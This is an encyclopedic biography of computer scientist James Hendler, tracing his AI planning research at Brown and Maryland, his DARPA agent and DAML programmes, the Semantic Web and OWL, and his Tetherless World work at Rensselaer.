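# James Hendler: a career in artificial intelligence, from Brown University and DARPA to Rensselaer

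## Doctoral work at Brown and research at Maryland, to 1998

James Hendler (born 1957) is an American computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI). He joined the University of Maryland in 1986 and stayed on its faculty for two decades, apart from a few years, starting in the late 1990s, at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Since January 2007 he has been a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, where he holds the Tetherless World chair. His early research was on programs that make plans, but he is better known as one of the originators of the Semantic Web, the proposal to publish web content with machine-readable meaning so that programs can combine it and act on it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) awarded him its Feigenbaum Prize in 2025.

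### Planning, knowledge representation, ontologies and agents

AI planning means automatically choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal. Hendler, Tate and Drummond explained in *AI Planning* (1990) that a planner starts from a description of the current world, a description of the desired world, and a set of operators, which are general descriptions of actions. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, a planner of the early 1970s. A STRIPS operator has preconditions (facts that must hold before the action can happen), a delete list (facts the action makes false) and an add list (facts it makes true). Before a hand can pick up a block, for example, the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand must be empty. The action deletes those three facts and adds the fact that the hand is holding the block. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when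 its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

To find such a plan, a planner searches through a great many possible ones. When several actions could work, a simple planner picks one, records where it made the choice, and continues. If it reaches a dead end, it returns to the last choice and tries the next alternative. This method, called backtracking, can discard a lot of work.

A planner also needs facts to reason about. Knowledge representation encodes facts and concepts in a form from which a program can draw inferences. Heflin, Hendler and Luke's *SHOE* (2000) describes one of the oldest forms, the semantic network, which is a set of concepts joined by labelled links. A frame system holds the same information by making each concept a frame with slots for its properties. "Is a" links let a program pass properties down from general concepts to particular ones. If elephants are grey and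 Clyde is an elephant, the program can infer that Clyde is grey without anyone having entered that fact.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. One for a university department might define professors, students and research groups, and the relation of membership between people and groups. A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf with some independence. Two agents that share an ontology can exchange facts without a person translating.

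### The dissertation: marker passing and SCRAPS

Hendler earned a bachelor's degree at Yale in 1978 and a master's in cognitive psychology at Southern Methodist University in 1981. He completed a second master's in 1983 and a doctorate in 1986 at Brown University, under Eugene Charniak, who worked on programs that understand stories. In a podcast interview, Knowledge Graph Insights' *Jim Hendler* (2026), he recalled starting in AI under Roger Schank at Yale and working for some years at Texas Instruments' AI laboratory before deciding he was an academic. When he received the Feigenbaum Prize, he told Brown's computer science department that Charniak had taught him how to do research and, more importantly, how to mentor the fifty or so doctoral students he has since advised.

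At Brown, Hendler worked on the problem that planning programs often failed to use stored knowledge that would settle a choice. In *Integrating Marker-Passing and Problem Solving*, a conference paper he published a year before receiving his doctorate, Hendler (1985) gave the example of a program whose goal is to satisfy its hunger. It can go to a restaurant or eat at home, and it already has the information that it has no money. A person would rule out the restaurant at once, but most planners of the time would choose at random, and half the time they would take the lack of money into account only when the bill came.

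These planners detected conflicts late because they built plans by starting with a coarse step and refining it. "Restaurant" becomes enter, order, eat, pay and leave; "order" becomes read the menu, decide and tell the waitress; and so on down to actions that need no further refinement. Conflicts mostly appear among these simplest actions, but the planner has to choose between options before those actions have been worked out. If it expanded every option fully before choosing, it would have to check every action against every fact, for every person or object that might fill each role, and the number of combinations would explode. Hendler thought parallel computers would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

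Hendler settled for an approximation. Marker passing sends symbolic tags outward through a network of linked concepts to find connections that may be relevant. Starting from "car", for example, the program tags everything one link away, such as "wheels" and "vehicle". From those it tags "rubber", "round" and "transportation", and it continues until it runs out of concepts or something stops it. If tags sent out from a second concept meet the first set, the program can read off the chain of links between the two starting points.

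The procedure follows links without checking whether the chain makes sense. It therefore takes little computation, but many of the chains it produces are worthless, and another process has to sort them.

Hendler's program, SCRAPS, had three parts: a planner called NASL, a marker passer, and a plan evaluator that inspected the chains. The planner and the marker passer shared a knowledge base written in FRAIL, a language Hendler had helped Charniak develop.

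1. The program receives the fact that there is no money. A rule in its knowledge base marks paying as something it cannot achieve.
2. NASL receives the goal of eating and looks up the ways to do it. It finds the restaurant and eating at home, and as it retrieves them the marker passer sends out tags from both. NASL then waits.
3. The tags from "restaurant" reach its steps, and one of these is paying. The marker passer reports a chain that runs from eating, through restaurant, to paying, which carries the mark "unachievable".
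4. The evaluator tries to throw the chain out. Do the tags meet at a concept with so many links that the meeting means nothing? Do they meet merely because two things belong to the same general class, as a dog and a boy are both animals? Neither is the case here, so the chain survives.
5. The evaluator looks for something useful in it and notices the "unachievable" mark at one end. It checks that the person who wants to eat is the person who would have to pay. This is the only real piece of logic in the process, and the program performs it on one chain instead of on every combination.
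6. The evaluator rules out the restaurant and tells NASL to go on. NASL takes the one option left and plans a meal at home.

The same mechanism could modify a plan as well as reject an option. In another of Hendler's examples, the program plans to buy a cleaver on a business trip. Tags spreading from "cleaver" reach "weapon", and tags spreading from "buying" reach the flight home and the weapons check at the airport, so the program detects the problem before buying anything and can plan to put the cleaver in checked luggage. In a third example, tags from a plan to fetch the newspaper and from the fact that it is raining meet at a rule about umbrellas, and the evaluator adds an umbrella to the plan.

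SCRAPS saves the work a planner would have done on a path that fails, plus the work of undoing it. But the evaluator spends time on useless chains, and Hendler said explicitly that the method loses its value if this takes longer than the backtracking would have. He supported the claimed saving with worked examples but gave no running times. The Brown programs only simulated the parallel passing of tags on an ordinary machine, because suitable hardware was not available, so the method's claimed speed depended partly on future computers.

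Hendler extended marker passing, a technique others had developed, from understanding sentences to choosing between plans. Ross Quillian had used spreading tags in the 1960s to work out the meaning of phrases, and in 1979 Scott Fahlman had designed NETL, a parallel system for making inferences with them. Charniak's group applied the idea to language. Hirst and Charniak's 1982 paper, *Word Sense and Case Slot Disambiguation*, used it on sentences such as "Nadia's plane taxied to the terminal", where three words have more than one meaning. Tags from the aircraft sense of "plane" meet tags from the airport sense of "terminal", which is evidence for both senses.

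Marker passing also found false connections, such as one between an airplane and a bowling ball, since both are objects made by people. Hirst and Charniak dealt with this by stopping tags at any concept with more than 42 connections, a number they admitted was a matter of experiment. The marker passer in SCRAPS instead gave each tag a starting strength and, at every concept, divided it by the number of neighbours before passing it on. A tag of strength 75 that leaves a concept with five neighbours reaches each of them with strength 15, and the tag stops when its strength falls below a limit. A long chain through concepts with few neighbours can therefore end up stronger than a short one through concepts with many. Charniak's *A Neat Theory of Marker Passing* (1986) gives the strength of a whole chain as Z² / (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ), where Z is the starting strength and each b is the number of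 branches at one concept along the chain.

Any setting of such a rule carries a risk, because a loose rule can give the evaluator too many chains to check and a strict one may exclude the one chain that matters. The evaluator also had a weakness, since its tests were rules of thumb that Hendler had written by hand. He hoped to replace some of them with a method Charniak was working on, which treats a chain as the outline of a proof and identifies what one would have to assume for the proof to work. In Charniak's version, roughly, the program accepts a chain only if the chain correctly predicts at least as many facts as it requires the program to assume.

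SCRAPS had more trouble when more than one person was planning. If John wants to buy a farm, Mary wants a job to earn money, and Bill wants to go to a restaurant, the marker passer connects all three through money and reports possible conflicts among them, even if they are strangers. SCRAPS could discard any chain that met at such a common concept when there was a single planner, but not when there were several, because people sometimes do share money (John and Mary might be married). Hendler was still redesigning the evaluator to handle such cases in 1985.

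The dissertation, *Integrating Marker-Passing and Problem-Solving* (1986), also proposed psychological experiments on whether something like spreading activation plays a part when people plan. Hendler kept this interest, and in the 2026 interview he described his own memory as calling up many associations and then winnowing them, much as SCRAPS did.

### Planning research at Maryland

Hendler went straight from Brown to the University of Maryland. Biographies differ on the appointments he held there. IW3C2's *Jim Hendler*, a 2006 conference biography, lists joint appointments in the computer science department and the Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, and an affiliation with the Institute for Systems Research. Some later biographies list the affiliation as a third joint appointment. The difference may have meant little at the time, since the Institute for Systems Research's news item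 *hendler semantic web featured on the bbc* (May 2006) describes him simply as a professor of computer science and of the institute.

By 1990 researchers had been writing planning programs for thirty years but had not settled on a vocabulary. Hendler, Mark Drummond and Austin Tate, who had written the planner NONLIN, wrote a survey that organized the field by problem instead of by date and tried to clarify terms that researchers were using in two senses. "Nonlinear", for example, could describe a planner that leaves the order of some steps open or one that can interleave the work on several goals. The survey discusses SCRAPS briefly, as one recent attempt to use parallelism to take a quick look at many options before choosing. Hendler and his colleagues also complained that most planners learned nothing, so they did no better when given the same problem again. Hendler had been working with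 Subbarao Kambhampati on a partial remedy, a system called PRIAR that recorded the reason for each part of a plan so that it could repair an old plan instead of starting afresh.

The survey reported several results on how hard planning can be, all for planners in the STRIPS tradition. But most practical systems since the mid-1970s had used another approach, hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which nobody had defined precisely. Hendler worked on this problem with Kutluhan Erol and Dana Nau at Maryland.

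An HTN planner is given tasks to carry out instead of a state of the world to bring about. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994), Erol, Hendler and Nau gave the example of a traveller who wants to go from Washington to Las Vegas, see a show and get rich before going home. These tasks, with any constraints on their order, form a task network. The planner can't execute some tasks directly, so it has methods for replacing each of them with a smaller network. For example, one method for going from X to Y is to rent a car and then drive. The planner keeps replacing tasks until only executable actions remain, and then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

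In STRIPS-style planning, any sequence of actions that ends in the right state is a solution, whereas in HTN planning only sequences that the planner's methods can produce count. For example, buying a house gets you a house but doesn't carry out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to state as a goal because the traveller ends up where he began.

Erol, Hendler and Nau proved that no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. A search will find a plan if there is one, but no procedure can always detect that there is none. This holds even without variables and with methods that fix the order of their own subtasks. The proof uses a known result that no program can decide, for every pair of grammars, whether they have a string in common. A grammar here is a set of rewriting rules that generates strings of letters. In the planning version of this question,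 methods represent the rewriting rules and actions represent the letters, and the planner must carry out one task for each grammar, interleaving the two. A fact called "turn" forces the grammars to alternate. Whenever the first grammar produces a letter, its action adds a fact that only the second grammar's action for the same letter can remove. A plan therefore exists exactly when both grammars can generate the same string, so a program that could decide every HTN problem could also decide the question about grammars, which is impossible.

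They then worked out which restrictions make the problem manageable. In the table below, NP-complete problems have no known method that is fast in every case. PSPACE problems need memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and EXPSPACE problems can need memory that grows exponentially.

| Tasks that need breaking down | Order of tasks | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|---|
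| Any number | Partly open | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any number | Fixed | PSPACE-hard; exponential time suffices | EXPSPACE-hard; doubly exponential time suffices |
| At most one per network, after all the others | Either | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| None | Partly open | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| None | Fixed | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

The row with at most one such task per network covers what is in effect STRIPS-style planning. This gave the authors an answer to colleagues who regarded task networks as only a way to speed up STRIPS. Any STRIPS problem has an HTN version with the same solutions, but some HTN problems have no STRIPS version, so HTN planning is strictly more expressive, and this added expressiveness makes it undecidable.

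These worst-case results do not show that the planners then in use were impractical. The problem becomes decidable if no task can recur within its own breakdown, which is often the case in manufacturing, where components are made and then assembled. A companion report, Erol, Hendler and Nau's *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), gave an HTN algorithm and proved it sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns is correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. A conference version of the complexity results, Erol, Hendler and Nau's *HTN Planning* (1994), appeared at that year's AAAI meeting.

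### PARKA and SHOE

At Maryland, Hendler also used the kind of parallel hardware that the Brown programs had only simulated. The Connection Machine was a supercomputer with very many simple processors, all executing the same instruction at once. Its original design owed much to Fahlman's NETL, as Evett, Spector and Hendler noted in *Knowledge representation on the connection machine* (1989), yet few AI researchers were using it. Hendler, Matthew Evett and others built PARKA, a frame system that ran on the machine. Evett's Maryland dissertation, *PARKA* (1994), was about the system.

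PARKA was fast at inheritance, the passing down of properties along "is a" links. A typical query asks for every frame that satisfies p conditions, such as everything that is grey and eats grass (p = 2). On an ordinary computer, the work tends to grow with the number of frames. PARKA took time proportional to d + p, where d is the depth of the hierarchy, because the processors could process a whole level in parallel. This is a large gain because knowledge bases grow much faster in width than in depth. For queries that required all conditions to hold at once, *Massively Parallel Support for Computationally Effective Recognition Queries* reports answers within tenths of a second on more than 100,000 frames.

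The special hardware turned out to be unnecessary. The group later rebuilt the system as Parka-DB on top of a standard relational database. According to the University of Maryland's *PARKA Publications*, Parka-DB held more than two million assertions in under 16 megabytes of memory on a single processor, and keeping most of the data on disk slowed it by only about 10%.

Looking back in the Knowledge Graph Insights interview, Hendler said that AI's long-standing problem was that it did not scale, and that he came to see machines as only part of the answer. The more interesting part was large numbers of people, all doing different things. A small team typing in facts was a poor way to collect a million of them, and by the mid-1990s many people were writing web pages. Hendler's dates for these years may be unreliable, since he placed his book *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence* in the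 1980s, but it came out in 1994.

In 1995 the Maryland group began SHOE, short for Simple HTML Ontology Extensions, to try to make web pages readable by programs as well as people. The earliest paper on the group's list, from 1996, is by Sean Luke, Lee Spector and David Rager. Hendler's name appears from 1997, and Jeff Heflin joined as an author later. SHOE added a few tags to HTML, the language of web pages. Browsers ignored these tags, but other programs could read them. RPI's *Simple HTML Ontology Extension* preserves the markup from Hendler's home page. One tag names the ontology in use, a vocabulary for computer science departments, and gives the web address where a program can look up its terms. Another puts Hendler in the category "professor", and a third records that he is a member of a research group. The markup identifies both Hendler and the group by their web addresses, so any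 other page can add facts about either.

A program called Exposé crawled the web for such pages and loaded what it found into PARKA, which answered users' queries. The tools are all on the University of Maryland's project site, *SHOE*. Hendler's page describes SHOE as the first ontology language embedded in the web. Heflin and colleagues claimed only that it was one of the first, which is the safer claim.

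They acknowledged that traditional knowledge representation suited the web badly. It assumed that a single authority kept the facts consistent, but anyone can put up a web page, and some people put up hoaxes. Pages also change without notice. A program will have read only a fraction of the web, so it can't treat a claim as false just because it hasn't found it. They estimated that the web had over two billion pages, and even one fact from each would overwhelm most reasoning systems. They concluded that a web language had to limit either what it could express or how thoroughly programs reasoned with it.

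Hendler took this view with him to DARPA, where he could fund other people's work on it. In Ontolog Forum's *Transcript for the [ontolog] Invited Speaker session* (2005), a discussion with ontology specialists, he said he had promoted web ontologies at DARPA partly to get them into use and partly because researchers had come to treat an ontology as an end in itself. SHOE also helped him gain an ally in Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. By Hendler's account, their ideas fit together because SHOE used web addresses to name things.

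SHOE remained in use for a while. One DARPA project set out to bring machine-readable markup to Intelink, a network of the US intelligence community. Its first working system, in fiscal year 2000, used SHOE, according to a DAML project slide from 2002. A year later the contractors had a prototype in DAML, the language developed in Hendler's own DARPA programme.

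## DARPA and the Semantic Web, 1998 to 2006

Hendler left DARPA on 25 September 2001, but his start date is less certain. In *Message from Jim Hendler* (2001), a farewell to the researchers he had funded, he praised what their technology had accomplished "over the past three years", which suggests he started in 1998. The National Academy of Public Administration, in *James Hendler*, dates his time there from 1999 to 2001. Maryland remained his employer, under an arrangement that lets universities lend staff to the federal government.

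Hendler was a programme manager in DARPA's Information Systems Office. DARPA's programme managers choose a problem, call for proposals and fund outside teams to work on it. By September 2000 he was also the office's Chief Scientist and was still directing DAML. Colleagues had asked what an "old hippy" was doing at the Defense Department. He answered that terrorism threatened the next generation more than a major war did, and he repeated this in his farewell two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

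### Three programmes for software agents

Hendler managed three programmes, which DARPA grouped under the name Agent-Based Computing. DARPA's *BAA 00-07 Proposer Information Pamphlet*, a call for proposals from late 1999 with Hendler as its technical contact, states the aim of making computing across the internet as easy as sharing information had become. The main users would be military, and the first uses would be against terrorism and the spread of weapons.

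Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) was the oldest of the three, and Hendler inherited it. Schmorrow (2002), in *The DARPA Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) Program*, described it as entering its final year after five years of development, which puts its start around 1997. Hendler's slides *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)* (2000) set out two problems: agents from different developers could not cooperate, and nobody knew how to stop a large, mixed population of agents from clogging a network or shutting systems down. The programme's answer to the first was an "agent grid". A developer would wrap an old military system in software that handled its connections to the grid, so that the system could work with agents without being rewritten. For the second, researchers tested auctions, voting and other ways of controlling groups of agents, from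 small teams to thousands.

The Taskable Agent Software Kit (TASK) was the most theoretical program. DARPA called agent development "a black art" and wanted mathematical models that could predict how a system of agents would behave. TASK also examined emergence, as when termites following simple rules build a complex hill. Nobody knew, in general, how to design termites that would build a particular hill, or how software could tell that the hill was finished.

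DARPA believed that agents could make little of raw data or ordinary language, so its DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) programme relied on people to annotate their data. In its call, DARPA told applicants that extracting the information automatically, by analysing language, was not a main focus. Relying on human annotation was reasonable in 1999, but it later became the programme's assumption most open to challenge.

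In its February 2000 description of DAML, DARPA set six tasks:

1. Create a markup language in which communities can annotate information with machine-readable meaning.
2. Build tools that add this markup to web pages without burdening the user.
3. Use the tools to build and test sets of agent programs.
4. Measure by experiment how much more productive the tools make people.
5. Apply the tools to other developers' agents, military problems and intelligence work.
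6. Hand the results over to commercial and military users.

The plan was to build the language on XML, a standard that lets people invent their own tags. XML can mark the word "Algol" as a programming language, a star or a research ship, but it can do little to describe how such things relate to one another, so an ontology would supply those relations.

Some sources date DAML to 1999 and others to 2000 because they count from different events. DARPA's deadline for abstracts was 29 November 1999. Two days later, Connolly posted the call, in *DARPA Agent Based Computing thingy* (1999), to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards. Full proposals were due in February 2000, and the programme officially began on 14 August 2000, according to Cover Pages' *DARPA Agent Mark Up Language (DAML)* (2000).

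The first phase was to last three years. Mike Dean of the contractor BBN counted 18 research teams in *DAML Program* (February 2002) and 19 a month later in *DARPA DAML Program*. By May 2003 there were 23, according to DAML's slides, and DARPA had extended the work through 2005. Murray Burke had taken over the programme by March 2002, and Mark Greaves and Michael Pagels ran it after him.

When he left DARPA, Hendler wrote that all the military services were adopting CoABS and that DAML was on its way into daily use in the intelligence community. Departing managers tend to describe their programs favorably, and the DAML work for Intelink had only reached the prototype stage.

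### Berners-Lee, the W3C and RDF

Tim Berners-Lee, one of the applicants, had coined the phrase "Semantic Web" before the DARPA programme began. He described the idea in his 1999 book *Weaving the Web*, in a passage reproduced in *Berners-Lee's Conception of the Semantic Web*, and predicted that it would finally produce the long-promised intelligent agents.

*Semantic Web Development* (2000), a proposal by Berners-Lee, Karger and colleagues, started from the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a W3C standard that states every fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In one of the proposal's examples, a search for the power of a BMW fails because the manufacturer's page uses the German term. Publishing a single statement that the two terms mean the same thing would let a program find the answer.

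Berners-Lee and his colleagues also wanted programs to exchange the reasoning behind their conclusions. Suppose one program controls who may read a page on a website, and another reports that a person belongs to an authorized group. Under the proposal, the second program would also send the steps by which it had reached that conclusion. The first program could check each step, even if it might not have found the argument itself. This required a richer language than RDF, with negation and with statements about "all" or "some" things of a kind.

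Hendler brought the DAML researchers working on ontologies to MIT on 19 and 20 July 2000, a few weeks before the program's official start, for W3C's *DARPA DAML jumpstart workshop* (2000). In September, Hendler (2000) told the RDF community that DAML would build on RDF Schema, RDF's vocabulary language. He credited Ora Lassila, a co-editor of the original RDF specification, with persuading the group to use RDF.

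### One fact in the language

Hendler kept a machine-readable description of his Maryland home page in two files, one in an XML format for programs and one in N3, a notation by Berners-Lee that people could read more easily. In his note about the files, *DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, he compared N3's statements to "subject verb object" in ordinary language.

In his September 2000 message, he wrote that he might state on that page, for example, that he was the facilitator of a meeting. The relation's name in the table is only illustrative.

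| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Plain sentence | Jim Hendler is the facilitator of the meeting. |
| RDF statement | Hendler (subject), facilitatorOf (relation), the meeting (object) |
| What the ontology adds | Whoever is facilitatorOf something is a Facilitator. Every Facilitator is a Person. |
| What a program can infer | Hendler is a Person. |

As in SHOE, the ontology can be on someone else's page, and Hendler's page only has to point to it. A program searching for people connected with the meeting will then find him, even though his page doesn't state that he is a person.

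RDF Schema could already support this inference. W3C's *A little bit about DAML* (2001) lists the more powerful statements that DAML added. For instance, an ontology could declare that two classes have no members in common, or limit how many values a property may have. If it declares that no person is an organization, and another page describes the meeting's facilitator as an organization, a program can detect the contradiction. DAML could also define a class by its properties. In an example by the software developer Uche Ogbuji, which Cover Pages reproduces, any snowboard with plate bindings is a race board, so nobody has to label each race board.

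### From DAML to OWL

European researchers were developing a similar language, OIL. An informal committee from both sides of the Atlantic merged the two into DAML+OIL, whose main version dates from March 2001. *The DARPA agent markup language* (2000), which Hendler wrote with Lassila, van Harmelen and others, had already described close cooperation with projects funded by the European Union.

In August 2001 the W3C announced a Web Ontology Working Group to turn this work into a standard. Hendler co-chaired it with the Dutch computer scientist Guus Schreiber. The new language needed a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each statement means, so that programmers building separate tools would agree on which inferences were valid. The group started from DAML+OIL, and the resulting Web Ontology Language, OWL, became a W3C standard in 2004.

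People could agree on the ontology part of the plan, but the second half, a language for rules and general logic called DAML-L, went more slowly. In September 2000, Hendler hoped for a working version in about six months. Two years later, he and three co-authors were still describing it as the next major enhancement.

### The 2001 article

Most people who know of the Semantic Web learned of it from Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila's *The Semantic Web* (2001), in the May issue of *Scientific American*. The article opens with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs regular physical therapy. Their software agents find a clinic that her insurance covers and that has suitable appointment times, divide the driving between the siblings and reschedule their less important commitments. Pete later has his agent explain how it chose the clinic.

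"The Semantic Web" argued that an agent could do this without being as intelligent as HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The clinic's web page would state in machine-readable form that Dr. Hartman worked there on Mondays. The agent would only have to combine such statements, because most of the intelligence would come from the people who wrote the pages.

In *Agents and the Semantic Web* (spring 2001), Hendler addressed the problem of getting people to mark up their web pages. They would not do so until they saw some benefit, and nobody would build the tools that showed the benefit until there were marked-up pages. DARPA was funding both the markup and the tools, and its contractors had to mark up their own project pages in DAML.

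Hendler argued that, in the long run, markup had to be a by-product of ordinary computer use, with no extra work for the user. A company that sells slide-show software could link each picture in its clip-art library to an ontology. Someone who put a cow and a donkey in a presentation would then publish the information that it contained farm animals, without knowing that ontologies existed. He admitted that the donkey might stand for a political party, but a search engine could still use the information as a clue.

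He also expected ontologies to be small, numerous and messy. In his example, Mary, who runs a pet shop's website, finds a biological ontology and a product ontology online, links to the parts she needs and adds a category for exotic pets. He predicted that within a few years virtually every company, university and government agency would want its web resources linked to ontologies.

### Back at Maryland

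Hendler returned to Maryland in 2001 as director of Semantic Web and agent technologies at the Maryland Information and Network Dynamics Laboratory. His group was called MINDSWAP, which stood for the laboratory's name plus "semantic web agents project", as he explained in *From Atom's to OWL's* (2005). By 2006 he was also directing the university's Joint Institute for Knowledge Discovery, according to IW3C2.

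MINDSWAP built tools that OWL needed. One was Pellet, a reasoner (a program that works out what follows from an ontology). Five people wrote the 2007 paper on Pellet, and Hendler lists three of them, Evren Sirin, Bernardo Cuenca Grau and Aditya Kalyanpur, as former thesis students.

The group also worked on getting agents to use web services, such as a site that sells tickets. In 2001 Hendler had suggested describing an online order form as a set of states with links between them. An agent could check this description before starting to see whether it had all the information needed to complete the form. A coalition of DARPA contractors developed a fuller scheme, DAML-S, an ontology that let a provider describe what a service did, how it worked step by step, and what messages to send it.

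A useful task often requires several services, called in the right order. Working out that order is a planning problem, and it suited the hierarchical task network (HTN) planning that Hendler had studied in the early 1990s, because DAML-S also breaks large processes down into smaller ones. With Sirin, Dana Nau and others, Hendler translated DAML-S descriptions into input for SHOP2, an HTN planner from Nau's group. Composite processes became methods for breaking down tasks, single services became actions, and the finished plan was a sequence of services to call. SHOP2 was a good fit because it plans steps in the order in which they will happen. It can therefore keep track of what earlier steps will have changed, and can consult services that only supply information, such as a timetable, while it is still planning.

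### Did it work?

Pascal Hitzler, who works on ontologies at Kansas State University, bluntly assessed the field at a Finnish anniversary event. Hitzler (2021), in *Semantic Web*, divided its history into an ontology period from 2001 to 2006, a linked-data period from 2006 to 2012, and a knowledge-graph period since then. He described the first period as hype followed by a crash. In his deliberately exaggerated version, the hype was that ontologies would produce artificial general intelligence. He said they "didn't even come close" and that people hardly reused them.

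The charge about general intelligence is unfair, because the *Scientific American* article had argued that agents could manage without it. The criticism about reuse is much more damaging, because Mary's pet shop depends entirely on reuse. An ontology that nobody else uses does not help one program understand another.

The agents did not arrive either. Soon after leaving Maryland, Hendler noted in an editorial, *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007), that there had been much research and talk but few real-world implementations. Almost two decades later, in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (2026), he, Lassila and Aidan Hogan of the University of Chile blamed the timing. They wrote that AI in 2001 was only just emerging from a long slump in funding and reputation, and that readers mostly ignored the part of the article about agents.

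That explains the neglect of agents better than it explains the shortage of markup. Markup did spread eventually, and largely for the reason Hendler had given in 2001, that people needed to get something for it. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary from 2011, powers features of the major search engines, so a site that uses it can get a more informative search result. Hogan and colleagues cite a survey that found JSON-LD, a format for embedding such data, on most of the websites it covered. They also count as achievements:

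- Wikidata, an openly editable knowledge graph that describes more than 100 million things;
- the knowledge graphs that many companies keep of their own data;
- hundreds of compatible ontologies in biomedicine, where researchers use them in diagnosis and drug discovery.

The biomedical ontologies are good evidence that some ontologies are reused, though Hitzler's claim about reuse concerned the early years. None of these achievements is an agent that can arrange a parent's therapy. Hogan and colleagues approvingly quote a description of the Semantic Web as a "catastrophically successful failure" and add "so far".

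Machine learning is a harder problem for the original vision, because it undermines the reason for asking people to add markup. DAML assumed that programs could not understand ordinary language, but large language models can read the clinic's page without markup and find out when Dr. Hartman works. Hogan and colleagues concede that the premise in 2001 was that one could "knowledge-represent such agents into existence", and that building them purely from symbols now looks more optimistic than it did then. But they think it equally optimistic to build agents purely from neural networks and then trust them with decisions about someone's health. They favour combining the two.

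Hogan and colleagues argue that today's "agentic" systems don't count as success because they don't really make decisions and act independently on someone's behalf, as an autonomous agent must. Pete and Lucy would need full access to their own data and control over what their agents did with it. Their agents would have to act on that data within the limits the two of them set, deal with other people's agents, explain themselves, and be reliable enough to trust.

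This reply is weak where it describes current systems as focused mainly on automating simple tasks. It offers no test of any system, and the description is out of date for programming, where agents now carry out long and difficult jobs with little supervision. Its points about data and trust are stronger, since a more capable model does not by itself give Pete control over his medical records, or give his agent a reason to believe what the clinic's agent tells it. Berners-Lee's proposal of 2000 had addressed the problem of trust through an exchange of reasons that could be checked.

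In the interview *From the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2026), Lassila said that he would use language models mainly to interpret human language, and would take the answers from a knowledge graph that people can inspect and correct. He thinks real autonomy will also need planning techniques. He and his co-authors expect the old problems of web services to return, including how an agent finds a service and how it combines several of them. Hendler's group at Maryland used SHOP2 to combine services.

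## Rensselaer and the Tetherless World chair, 2007 to 2026

Hendler moved to RPI on 1 January 2007. The university had announced his appointment on 14 June 2006 in *Web Visionary James A. Hendler Will Lead Tetherless World Research Constellation*. He was a visiting professor there before the move, according to RPI's *Computer Scientists Lay Out Vision for a "Science of the Web"*, which reports on an article he wrote with other computer scientists. They wanted researchers to study the web as a subject in itself, including why it had grown as it did and how it could protect trust and privacy.

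RPI uses the word "constellation" for a research group built around several senior professors in one field, with junior faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from several disciplines. Hendler was to take a leading part in setting up the Tetherless World constellation. "Tetherless" meant that people could get information anywhere, without being tied to a particular device. RPI expected phones, cameras, music players and laptops to converge. Hendler gave the example of using a handheld device to search for the scene where a man throws his hat at a statue and its head falls off, and getting the right clip from *Goldfinger*. Smartphones soon provided the device. The Semantic Web was meant to make the search possible, since a program could find the clip only if it had some description of what happens in it.

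The second chair went to Deborah McGuinness, who came from Stanford and was one of the creators of OWL. Newswise's *Web Language and Artificial Intelligence Expert Joins Tetherless World Research Constellation* describes her work on explanation, which aims to show people what a system relied on and when to trust it. Peter Fox took the third chair in 2008. He had spent 17 years at a solar observatory, where he lost time working out what other scientists' data meant and what its limits were. *Fox completes constellation* (Thomas, 2008), an article in RPI's student newspaper, reported Fox's prediction that scientists would routinely use the Semantic Web within five to ten years, whether or not they knew it.

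### Converting data.gov

In 2001, Hendler worried about how to get people to mark up their own web pages. His group at RPI instead took data that others had already published and converted it for them.

The US government launched data.gov in May 2009 to publish its datasets in one place. Hendler started the RPI project the next month, according to Route Fifty's *How researchers enhanced Data.gov using semantic technology* (2010). Li Ding, a research scientist, recalled Hendler telling him that the site was a great opportunity to use RDF. Ding did the early conversions with Dominic DiFranzo, a first-year doctoral student, and Sarah Magidson, an undergraduate from the University of Chicago.

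Most tables are simple to convert to RDF. Each row becomes a subject, each column heading a relation, and each cell an object. A row with fifty columns yields about fifty statements, or triples. As in SHOE, the names are web addresses, so two files can be linked even if their layouts differ.

One of the group's examples used the Environmental Protection Agency's Clean Air Status and Trends Network (CASTNET), whose sensors measure ground-level ozone and other pollutants across the country. The data.gov file listed readings by station but not the stations' locations, which DiFranzo said made the data more or less meaningless. The team found the locations in a dataset outside data.gov and linked the two. The station and figures below are made up to show how the link works.

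| Origin | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| data.gov file | Station 12 | ozone level | 41 parts per billion |
| Location file | Station 12 | latitude | 42.7 |
| Location file | Station 12 | longitude | −73.7 |

A program can now use SPARQL, the query language for RDF, to find every station that has an ozone level, a latitude and a longitude. The query matches statements that share a subject and returns one combined row for each station. If the two files used different addresses for the same station, somebody would first have to add a statement that both addresses refer to it. The team's application put the stations on a map, with ozone values for each area and readings from earlier years.

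An ordinary database could also have joined these two files, but the RPI team argued that RDF cost less. DiFranzo said that an agency would normally hire a contractor, who would spend a long time designing the database and take a couple of months to deliver. With RDF, he said, the team could take days, because it could skip most of the design work, export the results in JSON, a format web developers already used, and pass them to free tools such as Google's charting software. The group had built 40 demonstrations by May 2010, and undergraduates who had never seen the technology learned it in less than a week.

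The 40 demonstrations are good evidence that the method was quick, but the comparison with contractors is only DiFranzo's estimate, and a quick demonstration differs from a system that an agency has to maintain. Even with the data in RDF, a person had to notice that locations were missing and look for them.

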